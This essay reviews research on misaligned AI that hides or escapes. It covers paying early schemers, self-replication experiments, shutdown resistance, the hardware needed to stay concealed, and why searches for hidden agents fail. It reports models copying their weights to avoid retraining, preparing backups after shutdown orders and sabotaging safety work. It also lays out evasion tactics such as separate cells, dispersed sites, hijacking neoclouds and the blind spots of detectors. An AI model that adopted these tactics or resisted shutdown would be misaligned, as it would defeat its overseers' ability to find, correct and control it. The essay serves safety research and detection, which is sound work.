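Other researchers would offer a misaligned AI a reward for admitting that it is misaligned. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical misaligned model in March 2028 that is too weak to seize power. It mostly does its work, quietly sabotages some safety research and never attempts a takeover. In December its developer deploys a stronger misaligned model, which eventually leads to a takeover. The paper proposes paying the earlier model to demonstrate its misalignment and stop the sabotage. The money would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, and the AI could spend it on anything harmless.

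The deal relies on the same pressure that might otherwise make an AI act early. The AI knows it will be replaced by a successor that probably won't share its aims. Redwood Research is considering AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. For such an AI, a guaranteed reward worth 2% of total victory would be a good offer. If the AI thought people had only a 25% chance of keeping their promise, the reward would have to be worth more than 4%. *Making deals with AIs* (Finlinson and West, 2025) likewise suggests that AIs clever enough to scheme but unlikely to escape might accept fairly little compensation.

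Researchers have tried bargaining with a real model at least once. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object openly to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters, and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money worked no better than offering to take the objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The result shows that an offer can change a model's behaviour, though perhaps for reasons unlike those of the strategic AI in the 2028 story.

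People who expect AIs to hide can reply that the AIs most worth offering payment to are the least likely to accept it. Redwood Research agrees that a powerful AI that always wants more resources would probably ignore the offer and try to take over. A weaker one might refuse too. Salib points out that an AI that reveals its misalignment risks being modified or kept out of use by its developer, so it may lose more than the reward is worth.

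### Making promises believable

An AI has good reasons to doubt any offer from its developer. The developer controls most of what the AI sees and routinely tests it in invented situations, and offering a fake reward would be a good way to catch a misaligned model. The AI also has no legal means of keeping any money it was paid if the developer decided to take it back.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) sets out one remedy. A company would reserve a pair of markers for statements that it guarantees to be true, stop outsiders from using them, and report quarterly on whether it had kept the rules. It would also save the weights of every model it deployed, so that it could compensate the model later. The draft develops a proposal by Lukas Finnveden in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, which included compensation for AIs that are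 harmed by helping humans.

Saved weights could also ease the time pressure. After OpenAI stopped running one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, some people on social media predicted that future AIs would conclude they had nothing to lose by going further. *Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior* disagrees, because companies retire nearly all their models quickly anyway, and OpenAI had kept this one's weights. An AI with long-term aims might therefore do best if humans reach a safe future and run it again. That would give it a reason to wait without hiding, provided it believed people would run it again.

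People also have to be able to trust the AI. *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais* recommends deals that both sides can complete and check quickly, with payments that humans can't take back. An AI could hand over evidence of misalignment in such a deal, but a promise never to seize power can't be completed and checked quickly. Transformer notes that rewards can also backfire, because an AI that expects payment for proof of past scheming might scheme more and keep the proof to sell.

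Such deals have fairly clear limits when the AI is already running in secret. It could offer the location of one copy, and investigators could check the server the same day. But they couldn't verify a promise that it had no other copies, and the AI would have a strong reason to keep one hidden in case they broke their own promises.

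## The case that a hidden AI would be found or stay too small to matter

People who worry less about hidden AI mostly accept that a small hidden AI could survive, but doubt that it could grow large and stay hidden. Much of their argument is that it is hard to grow without leaving traces.

According to *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), an AI agent sustaining itself would have to obtain resources, avoid discovery and shutdown, and keep improving, for instance by starting more copies of itself. More copies can do more work, but each one needs a machine to run on, a way to get that machine, and electricity that appears on someone's bill.

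### The 2024 debate

Much of the later argument goes back to Charbel-Raphael Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), a forum post, and the comments beneath it. Segerie worried about AIs that copy themselves from one computer to another, earn the money they need to keep running, and adapt to whatever people do to stop them. If renting a processor costs $1 an hour, an AI that could reliably earn more than that could rent a second processor, earn more with both, and so on. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off eventually, but by then getting rid of the AI might be far too expensive, because a single surviving copy could start the spread again.

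The AI researcher Richard Ngo considered the danger from escaped AIs overrated when the AIs have roughly human ability. He thought an escaped AI would have to operate "at the fringes of human society" and constantly fight off attempts to find it and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models, with far less compute. Once it was spending a lot of money, it would have to fool the police and everyone it dealt with. Ngo accepted that a superintelligence could do all this.

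Ryan Greenblatt suggested that rogue AIs would have a vast supply of skilled labour, which no human organisation has ever had. Ngo answered that the more labour they had, the easier they would be to detect. He also thought that people would struggle to stop AIs from committing crimes but could fairly easily stop them from paying for compute. But one commenter had rented three eight-processor servers the week before without any identity check.

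Hjalmar Wijk defended a narrower claim than Segerie's. He argued that people might find it hard to shut down every rogue AI of roughly human ability, even with a concerted effort. Large numbers of suitable processors are scattered around the world and nobody tracks them, and insurgent groups and hacker networks have often survived determined attempts to eliminate them. But Wijk agreed that people could limit the AIs' scale by shutting them out of most of the supply of processors. He thought the AIs' position would get worse as sellers took more care over newer and better processors. He did not claim that the surviving AIs could take over.

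Ngo and Wijk therefore disagree less than they seem to. A few hundred copies could be almost impossible to eliminate and still too few to threaten anyone. Whether they are too few depends partly on how much a hidden AI can do with modest hardware.

### How much hardware a hidden AI would need

By a rough calculation, one copy of a model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) would draw about 20 kilowatts before cooling, about as much as three home car chargers running day and night. This assumes that each copy runs one agent and that each parameter takes up one byte, so the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. A common type of AI server has eight processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in all, so each copy needs two servers, at an assumed 10 kilowatts each.

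A thousand such copies would draw 20 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 16,000 American homes. At a single site this would be conspicuous, because an electricity company has to agree to supply that much and will want to know who is asking. But nobody could find the copies by looking for a discrepancy in data centres' total electricity use. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts, and 20 megawatts is about 0.04% of it.

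At Segerie's figure of $1 an hour each, however, the 16,000 processors would cost $140 million a year. Ngo pointed out that AIs using even millions of dollars of compute would in effect be large criminal organisations, which the authorities have many ways of detecting.

The most important assumption is that each copy runs only one agent. A server generating text spends much of its time reading the weights from memory, and it can use each reading for many tasks at once. The two servers running a copy have 280 gigabytes left over after loading the weights, so if each task needs 5 gigabytes of its own (another assumption), one copy can run 56 agents. A thousand agents then need only 36 servers, which rent for about $2.5 million a year, an amount many ordinary businesses spend on computing.

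The hardware a hidden AI needs also depends on the size of the model. Greenblatt guessed that a future model's weights might take up 5 terabytes even after compression to half a byte per parameter, and that each copy might need 8 to 12 servers. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to the same degree, fits on a single gaming graphics card.

| A thousand agents running on | Hardware | Power |
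|---|---|---|
| A one-trillion-parameter model, one agent per copy | 2,000 servers | 20 MW |
| The same model, 56 agents per copy | 36 servers | 0.36 MW |
| Greenblatt's 5-terabyte model, one agent per copy | 8,000 to 12,000 servers | 80 to 120 MW |
| A 30-billion-parameter model, one agent per card | 1,000 gaming cards | about 0.45 MW |

Small models are much easier to hide because so many ordinary computers can run them. Jack Clark describes a research prototype of a computer virus that runs AI models on the machines it infects. But small models are much less capable. When the debate resumed on LessWrong in 2026, one writer argued that defenders would use the best models to fix any weakness a small model could find. Another replied that a small model only needs to be good at breaking in, spreading and staying hidden.

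A thousand hidden agents therefore look quite feasible, but very large numbers don't. Even if each copy ran 56 agents, a million agents would need about 360 megawatts and $2.5 billion a year in rent. A hundred million would need about 36 gigawatts, nearly two-thirds of what the world's data centres drew on average in 2025. An AI population as large as Karnofsky described could exist only as a workforce that people knew about and paid for.

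### Whether finding one site leads to the rest

An AI could make itself harder to notice by spreading over many small sites. If the model is large, each site would probably need to hold a whole copy, because the processors that run a copy have to exchange data for every word they produce. Wijk estimated that an ordinary data-centre network would probably be only just fast enough for a very large model spread over 20 servers. Home connections are far slower than that.

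More sites also mean more landlords, accounts and invoices that could expose the AI. In the toy model from earlier, suppose that each site has a 0.5% chance of being discovered by people each month, and that finding one site always leads them to all the others. With 10 sites, the AI's monthly risk is 4.9%. With 100 sites it is 39%, and with 1,000 it is over 99%. In the two-year example, hiding is worthwhile only if the monthly risk is below about 9.1%, so the AI could have at most 19 sites.

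But if each site reveals nothing about the others, an AI with 1,000 sites would lose only about five a month, and would stay the same size if it opened five new ones each month. Wijk suggested a similar arrangement, in which rogue AIs could operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security.

Cells of this kind would be hard to keep separate. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so a mistake that exposed one cell would probably help investigators find others. If the AI plans to fight eventually, its copies will also need to act together. That would be hard without communication, which would leave a trail between the cells.

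The events at OpenAI in 2026 give mixed evidence. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, describes three large groups of agents that formed there one after another over three months, while staff remained largely unaware of the extent of the activity. Growth did make the agents more noticeable, as Ngo would expect. According to Huxiu's Chinese digest of the essay, *人类历史上第一次大规模AI失控始末* (2026), the first group sent so many messages that an internal server crashed, but staff fixed the fault without realising what had caused it.

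More cases came to light, however, after the attack on Hugging Face became public. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reported in mid-September that details of many other instances involving OpenAI's agents had surfaced in the previous two weeks. This suggests that one discovery can lead to others, at least when a single company's agents are responsible and the company has kept records. Investigators tracing rented servers in several countries would have much less evidence. There is also no known case of full escape to learn from, since *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still counted it as hypothetical in October.

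### Falling behind newer models

A hidden AI may fall behind even if nobody finds it. Jan Leike made this argument about self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights off its developer's servers. He thinks a developer probably couldn't reverse this, because copies are easy to make and hard to track down. But to build better models, the escaped model would need many processors and excellent research skills. Even if it only tried to make itself smarter, it would face alignment problems that human researchers haven't solved, and the result might not share its aims.

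Leike therefore expects an escaped model to become outdated and lose influence. It might settle into a niche, quite possibly a criminal one, that pays for its computing. He still thinks this would do enough harm to be worth preventing. He also points out that tighter security makes escape harder, so any model that does escape will be more capable and therefore more harmful.

Falling prices would put more pressure on such a model. At the rate of decline Emberson and Roodman found, a job that earned the model $1 when it escaped would earn about 8 cents after a year. Prices fall partly because hardware gets cheaper, and a hidden AI could rent that hardware too, but its rivals would also be running better models. A model that committed fraud instead wouldn't have to compete for customers, but its victims would have better defences each year.

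Some hidden AIs could avoid the problem by switching to another model, as an OpenClaw agent can. This would help only if the new model, given the same text files, pursued the same aims.

Épiphanie Gédéon replied to Ngo that an AI might not have to compete at all. If its only goal was to make as many copies of itself as possible, it could pay for computers or spread to other people's, and then lie dormant. By then it might already be hard to remove. The hardware calculation hardly applies to a dormant copy, because a terabyte fits on an ordinary disk, which needs no electricity while unplugged. But a dormant copy earns nothing, gains no influence, and falls further behind every month.

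Greenblatt raised a more serious difficulty. An escaped AI falls behind only if other AIs keep improving. If people slowed AI development because it had become dangerous, hidden AIs could keep improving and might overtake the models that people still controlled. Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI development could also easily hold back rogue AIs. Greenblatt thought this was probably true, with perhaps 60% confidence. He guessed that a serious attempt at a slowdown would be about 20% less likely to work if quite powerful AIs were at large.

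### Defenders with AIs of their own

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered what happens when humans have capable AIs of their own. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and misaligned AIs control 1%. Whatever strategy the misaligned AIs use to gain influence, humans can have their own AIs use it too, with 99 times the resources. The misaligned AIs should then end up with only about 1% of the influence. Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption, after an argument in game theory in which one player does at least as well as another by adopting the same strategy.

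In the 2026 debate, the writer who expected defenders to outmatch small models applied that view to hidden AI, and forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the compute used for running AI. The leading companies already use more than a tenth of all AI compute. Machines that can run the best models are so valuable that their owners have good reason to notice when someone steals time on them. If an AI openly took over a data centre, the owners would probably switch the data centre off and start again.

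Even one percent of AI agents may be enough to matter. Jason Li estimated that 33 million to 171 million agents would be running on the most advanced models at the end of 2027. One percent of that would be 330,000 to 1.7 million agents, far more than the number of people in a large criminal organisation. People could still have 99 times as many agents looking for the hidden ones, if they could trust those agents and used them for the search.

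Using AIs to search for a hidden AI could fail for two reasons. If people haven't learned to give AIs the aims they intend, the searching AIs might share the hidden AI's aims, especially if they are copies of the same model. Defenders also have to protect a great many machines, while a hidden AI needs only a few unprotected ones, and even the best defensive AI can't protect a hospital that hasn't installed it. A commenter who works in IT security estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a targeted attack by a moderately skilled intruder for more than a few weeks. That estimate may be too high, because much of the commenter's work is with companies in trouble and the allowance they made for this may be too small.

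Shutting down AI systems around the world may remove most copies of a rogue AI, but it may also remove the best tools for finding the rest. In a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., players ordered such a shutdown after an AI openly turned on humans. They needed a few months to do it thoroughly, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. According to one participant, most of the players agreed afterwards that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, partly because they had shut down the AIs that could have competed with it. An exercise like this is better evidence of what its players believe than of what would happen.

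In 2026, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, warned that neoclouds, the smaller firms that rent out AI processors, have limited cybersecurity, according to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*. He predicted that the next AI agents to go rogue successfully would try to take over a neocloud and run more copies of themselves. MindStudio adds that many kinds of start-ups have been moving into the business, so some of the firms have little experience in it.

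A rental firm would solve several of a hidden AI's problems. It has the building, the electricity contract and the processors, and people expect to see steady heavy use there. The 36 servers in the calculation above could be a small part of its stock. But the firm makes its money by renting out those servers, so it has a reason to investigate if 36 of them are busy without a paying customer. Sutskever urged neoclouds to improve their security and companies with strong security models to help them. That help would extend the defenders' advantage in AI to the firms that most need protection.

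Other warnings that year concerned AIs that would do little hiding. In September, Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that researchers increasingly thought an AI could plausibly break away and follow its own agenda. In November, IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reported a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that rogue agents could take over the internet. People would notice an AI that spread so widely, but it would need to stay hidden only until it could grow faster than they could remove it.

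Ngo was more concerned about AIs that never have to escape. He wrote that while a few rogue AIs struggled to survive, people would be deliberately running millions of others, some perhaps misaligned, on tasks as sensitive as AI research. An AI that hides only its aims barely faces the conflict between growth and concealment, because its owners supply the hardware, pay for the electricity, and will run more copies of it if it does its job well.

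## Whether AI systems can keep themselves running without human help

An AI system can now break into a poorly defended server, install a working model there and start it, at least when researchers tell it to. To last for months, it would also have to pay for its machines, recover when people switch some of them off, and adapt as defences improve. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an AI that could do all of this and would treat each machine it ran on as disposable. Researchers have tested copying far more than the other abilities, probably because a copying experiment takes hours and a survival experiment would take months.

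### The first copying experiments

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two models that anyone could download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They told each model to start a second copy of itself on the machine it was already using. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10. The machine had no defences against this, and neither model refused. The task was roughly what a technician does when setting up a new server, and the models could be clumsy at it. In one failed trial, the model tried to fix a suspected conflict between two programs by shutting down the one it was running on.

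In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the same group, Pan, Dai and colleagues, tested whether 32 models could copy themselves to a separate machine. The researchers supplied the login details, so the models didn't have to break in. Eleven models made a working copy at least once in ten trials, and the best did so seven times. One with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a decent personal computer, succeeded three times.

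The group also made the target machine harder to use, but reported only individual successes, not success rates. Qwen2.5 72B coped with missing software and with a disk that was too full, where it deleted existing files to make room. Deleting a host's files would probably soon expose a hidden AI.

### From separate skills to whole attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a set of tests called RepliBench, with separate tasks for obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, setting up a copy and keeping access to the machine. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at simplified tasks for getting money and compute, such as passing an identity check or buying compute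 from a cloud provider. They did worse at setting up a copy and keeping it in place.

An AI can score well on separate tasks and still be unlikely to complete all of them. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of five independent steps, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. AISI also cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try to without being told to.

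In May 2026, the research group Palisade published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which tested the whole sequence. The researchers told models to break into a particular server and leave a complete, working model on it. They gave the server one fairly simple weakness and none of the defences a real company would normally have. The Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models couldn't, because their developers don't release the weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead.

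| Model tested | Model copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
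| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Nearly all of that gain was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but left a working copy in only two. AISI had identified setting up a copy as one of the weaknesses of AI models in 2025, and by early 2026 the best model had largely overcome it on an undefended server. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

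Although Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single processor, it did as well as GPT-5.4. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.4 because it had to move a file of about 119 gigabytes, which is larger than Qwen3.6-27B's own weights.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped the experiment. They had chosen all the servers in advance and pointed each copy to the next one.

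Outside a laboratory, an AI would have to find its own targets. Air and colleagues think this would probably be the main obstacle, because few servers on the internet have suitable processors and are also easy to break into. A rough calculation supports them. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in 10 days, and only one would have to succeed to replace it. Even Opus 4's 6% success rate would be more than enough if there were always another easy target. The supply of easy targets therefore matters much more than whether the success rate is 6% or 81%.

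*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that had to search for its targets, although only within one network. The researchers built a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, around a downloadable model and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. In 15 seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62%. Only machines with suitable processors could run the model. Copies of the worm on other machines sent queries to those machines and could do little without them. The researchers had also written an elaborate program to guide the model, so their results are better evidence of what a person could build than of what a model would do by itself.

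### Copies on cheap devices

If easy targets with powerful processors are scarce, an AI could use weaker devices, which are plentiful. Zhou and Freeman tested this for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them all in order. The larger downloadable model GLM-5.2 and some stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

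The team also bought 15 Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, to check that such hardware could run a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that they split a 26-billion-parameter model across the boxes, and it produced less than half a token (a word or part of a word) per second. The researchers tested spreading on simulated devices, which they had made easy to break into.

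An AI like this would be hard to get rid of but very weak. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to prepare for a world where such replicators "are here to stay". But each copy would probably take a day or more to make. Criminals have taken over more than two million devices in a single network, and Stanciuc reports that even this many would have only about the computing power of 40 high-end processors. That equals five of the eight-processor servers in the earlier hardware calculation. These results fit the position that Ngo and Wijk more or less shared.

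### Recovering from a shutdown

An AI that runs for months will lose machines, and it has to notice and respond sensibly. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this at Shanghai AI Laboratory with 21 versions of various models (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2026). Each version ran as a service on a cluster of computers, with instructions to keep the service available. An automated process kept shutting down copies of the service. Adding more copies helped only briefly, because the process shut those down too. To succeed, the AI had to start a separate service that the process wouldn't touch.

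Fourteen of the 21 models never succeeded. Many kept adding copies to the old service while the process was removing them. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in 70% of trials, but in only 40% when it reasoned at length first. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 20%, and in 80% of trials it created more copies than the researchers considered reasonable, which would make an AI that was trying to hide easier to notice. All the models were from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer ones might well do better.

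This test was also fairly easy. The agents had permission to start services on the cluster, they didn't have to move any weights to an outside machine, and the automated process didn't look for the new service. In a similar test, Pan and colleagues told Qwen2.5 72B to stop anyone from killing its program, and it set up a second program that restarted the first. That works against someone who kills the first program and doesn't check on it afterward, but someone who wanted the AI gone would look for whatever was restarting it.

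None of these experiments included anyone trying to find the copies. Guan and colleagues gave their worm no way to hide its traces, because they didn't want to help criminals. Success in these studies therefore means that a copy started and responded, which is a much lower standard than surviving a search.

### Earning money and adapting

There is even less evidence on whether AI systems can earn money. *OpenLife* (2026) describes a long-running experiment with AI agents that are meant to earn enough to cover their own running costs. Around day 79, one agent compiled 20 of its essays into a short book and put it on sale, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. This was the first money any of the agents had earned outside tasks that the researchers assigned. At $1 an hour, $5 would pay for five hours on one processor. The project still covered the agents' running costs, so the experiment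 has not yet shown that an agent can support itself.

Whether an AI can support itself through honest work may be the wrong test for a hidden AI, which could steal computing time, as the worm did, or commit fraud. It would have little trouble making payments, because software can already use ordinary financial services, and a cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent pay for things without a person approving each purchase. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, because whoever runs its servers can still switch them off. That matters less for a hidden AI, because the server's operator may not know what is running on it.

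There is even less evidence about whether AI systems can adapt over months. The worm ran for a week at a time and used some new information, exploiting three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training ended. The OpenLife agents ran for much longer, but nobody was trying to remove them.

An AI might also adapt by evolution, if its copies differed slightly and the more successful ones spread. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models could improve this way, and that selection tended to lower the rate at which copies changed. A language model can lower this rate to zero, which stops its copies from evolving. An AI that wanted its copies to keep its aims would have a reason to do that, but would then need another way to keep up with newer models. Hintze also tested models that reproduced by training a new model on their own output,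 and concluded that this is still technically and economically infeasible for large models.

### Copying without being told to

Most of these models copied themselves because researchers told them to. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even as the models' measured ability rose.

Some experiments prompt a model towards copying itself without directly ordering it to. Pan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 72B to read a notice about a system update and keep the system running throughout. According to the notice, the old version would shut down permanently. In one trial, the model copied itself to another machine. The request to keep the system running came close to asking for this, and the notice may have suggested the idea, because it gave the risk of self-replication as the reason for the update.

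A model's circumstances can greatly change how often it tries to escape. In an experiment cited by Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the chance, the model tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In the toy model, an AI that expects retraining has the strongest reason to escape, so a low rate of attempts under ordinary conditions is only modestly reassuring.

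Refusals give some protection, but they are inconsistent. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first server, in none against the second and in 78% against the third. Anyone who downloads a model can also train it to stop refusing. As of May 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies no longer treated the ability to self-replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards.

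In the most recent case of unrequested copying, a pseudonymous developer left Google's Gemini 4 Neon on a virtual machine with a farewell note, no task and the login details for an unused server, according to EconoTimes' *Gemini 4 Neon Made Server Copies in Two Tests, Developer Says* (2026). Within about 30 hours, the model had copied its setup to two servers and won its first prize money, from a programming contest. In a second test, it received emailed orders to shut down from an unfamiliar address, and within an hour of the follow-up message it had a backup copy ready on another server. Other leading models stopped when nobody was directing them.

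Two informal tests by one person are weak evidence of how often this would happen, and the login details left beside a farewell note were a fairly strong hint to the agent. The backup contained only the agent's files and settings, so, like an OpenClaw agent, it still relied on an outside provider to run the model.

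## Why searches for hidden AI may be too imprecise

Nobody in the copying experiments was looking for the copies. In a real search, investigators would have to pick out a few hidden AIs from millions of legitimate programs. Their methods could easily raise too many false alarms, miss the same copies every time, or find nothing and provide little evidence that no AIs are hidden. The examples below use invented numbers to show how each of these problems happens.

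### Too many false alarms

Suppose 10 million accounts belong to AI agents, and 100 of the agents are rogue. A detector catches 90% of the rogue agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms lead to a rogue agent. The detector rarely flags a harmless account, but there are so many harmless accounts that false alarms far outnumber true ones.

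People often overlook this effect, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small office network that records a million events a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. If the software caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

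Nobody knows how rare rogue agents are. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes decoy servers that Palisade put online to attract hackers. Of the 8,130,731 interaction attempts the servers recorded, only eight looked as though they might have come from an AI agent. The share would probably be much higher today, because agents are far more common.

Whether false alarms matter also depends on how much work they take to check. If each alarm in the example took an hour, checking them all would take about five person-years, which seems worthwhile for finding 90 rogue agents. But if the detector raised that many alarms every day, checking them would keep more than 1,200 investigators busy. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting before responding.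 Waiting lets evidence build up, but it also gives a hidden AI more time to spread.

A second check can remove nearly all the false alarms. If investigators ran another detector with the same error rates on the 10,090 flagged accounts, it would correctly flag 81 rogue agents and wrongly flag only about 10 harmless ones, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining alarms would be real. However, the two checks together would miss 19 rogue agents, up from 10 with the first check alone.

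This works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. The harmless accounts that the first one flagged probably behave oddly in some way, so a similar detector might flag them too. If it flagged 20% of them, there would still be 2,000 false alarms, and only about 4% of the alarms would be real.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, ran into this problem while looking for AI agents that employees run on company computers without permission. Their tests included "behavioural twins", programs identical to an agent except that they talk to a service that isn't AI. Two rules based only on behaviour each flagged every twin, so requiring both rules to agree would not have removed any of these false alarms. They then built a detector that also used the identity of the service. It flagged none of the twins and found each of 12 test agents in most runs.

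The test was small and used only one computer. It also measured how well the detector found agents of any kind. Finding rogue agents is harder, because a rogue agent may well connect to the same AI service as one that an employee uses for spreadsheets.

### Copies that a search never sees

Imagine a hidden AI with 1,000 copies. One search method catches 950 of them nine times in ten but never catches the other 50, perhaps because they run on machines that keep no records. The searchers sweep three times:

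| Sweep | Copies caught | Copies left | Share of those left that the method can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 855 | 145 | 34% |
| Second | about 86 | about 60 | 84% |
| Third | about 9 | about 51 | 98% |

To the searchers, this would look like success, because each sweep finds about 90% fewer copies than the one before. Ecologists use shrinking catches like these to estimate how many animals live in an area. Using the same calculation, the searchers would conclude that there were originally 950 copies (855² ÷ (855 − 85.5)) and that only one was left after three sweeps. They would need a different method to discover the other 50.

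The survivors could also multiply. Suppose the 60 copies left after the second sweep grow back to 1,000, and each new copy is as hard to see as the one that made it. About 840 of them would then be invisible to the method, and the next sweep would catch 144 copies, compared with 855 in the first. Antibiotics can leave resistant bacteria behind in a similar way. But if the 50 were invisible only because of the machines they were on, the method could easily catch any new copies on ordinary machines.

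Repeating a search can find agents that a single search misses by chance. In Canale and Soulis's tests, a single scan had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an agent that ran only occasionally. Their detector scans every hour, so if each scan had an independent one-in-three chance of success, the agent would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of going unnoticed for a whole day. But the detector missed a few kinds of agent altogether, and more scans would not have found those.

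### What an empty search shows

Suppose investigators think there is a 1% chance that a hidden AI is running on a network. They carry out a search that would find it half the time if it were there, and they find nothing. The chance that it is there falls to

0.01 × 0.5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99) ≈ 0.5%

So a search that finds nothing only halves a chance that was already small. If repeated searches gave independent results, ten empty ones would lower the chance of a hidden AI to about 1 in 100,000. But if the search fails half the time because it cannot detect half of all possible hidden AIs, the other nine searches add nothing, and the chance stays at 0.5%.

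Searches that find nothing are also unlikely to settle arguments about hidden AI, because people who start with very different estimates can all update correctly and still disagree widely. The search that lowered the investigators' estimate from 1% to 0.5% would lower the estimate of someone who started at 50% to 33%.

Unless investigators test a search, they can only guess how often it would succeed. Bollinger and colleagues recommend exercises in which researchers release autonomous agents in a controlled environment and see which signs reveal them. These exercises would help, but they would measure only how well a search finds the kinds of agent the researchers thought to release.

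### The traces a hidden AI might leave

In a June 2026 study, Bollinger and colleagues tried to work out in detail what searchers should look for. Over twelve weeks, they reviewed existing research and interviewed 14 experts, including security engineers, AI safety researchers and people who investigate human rights abuses or the spread of nuclear weapons. The team focused mainly on open-source intelligence, meaning evidence that outsiders can gather without secret or privileged access.

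For its two threat models, the escaped agent and the authorised one in the defence ministry example, the team listed 12 traces and rated how feasible each would be to detect and how much it would reveal:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users caught an AI misbehaving | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or skilled than the task needs | High | High |
| Traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
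| Plausible explanations that conceal what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
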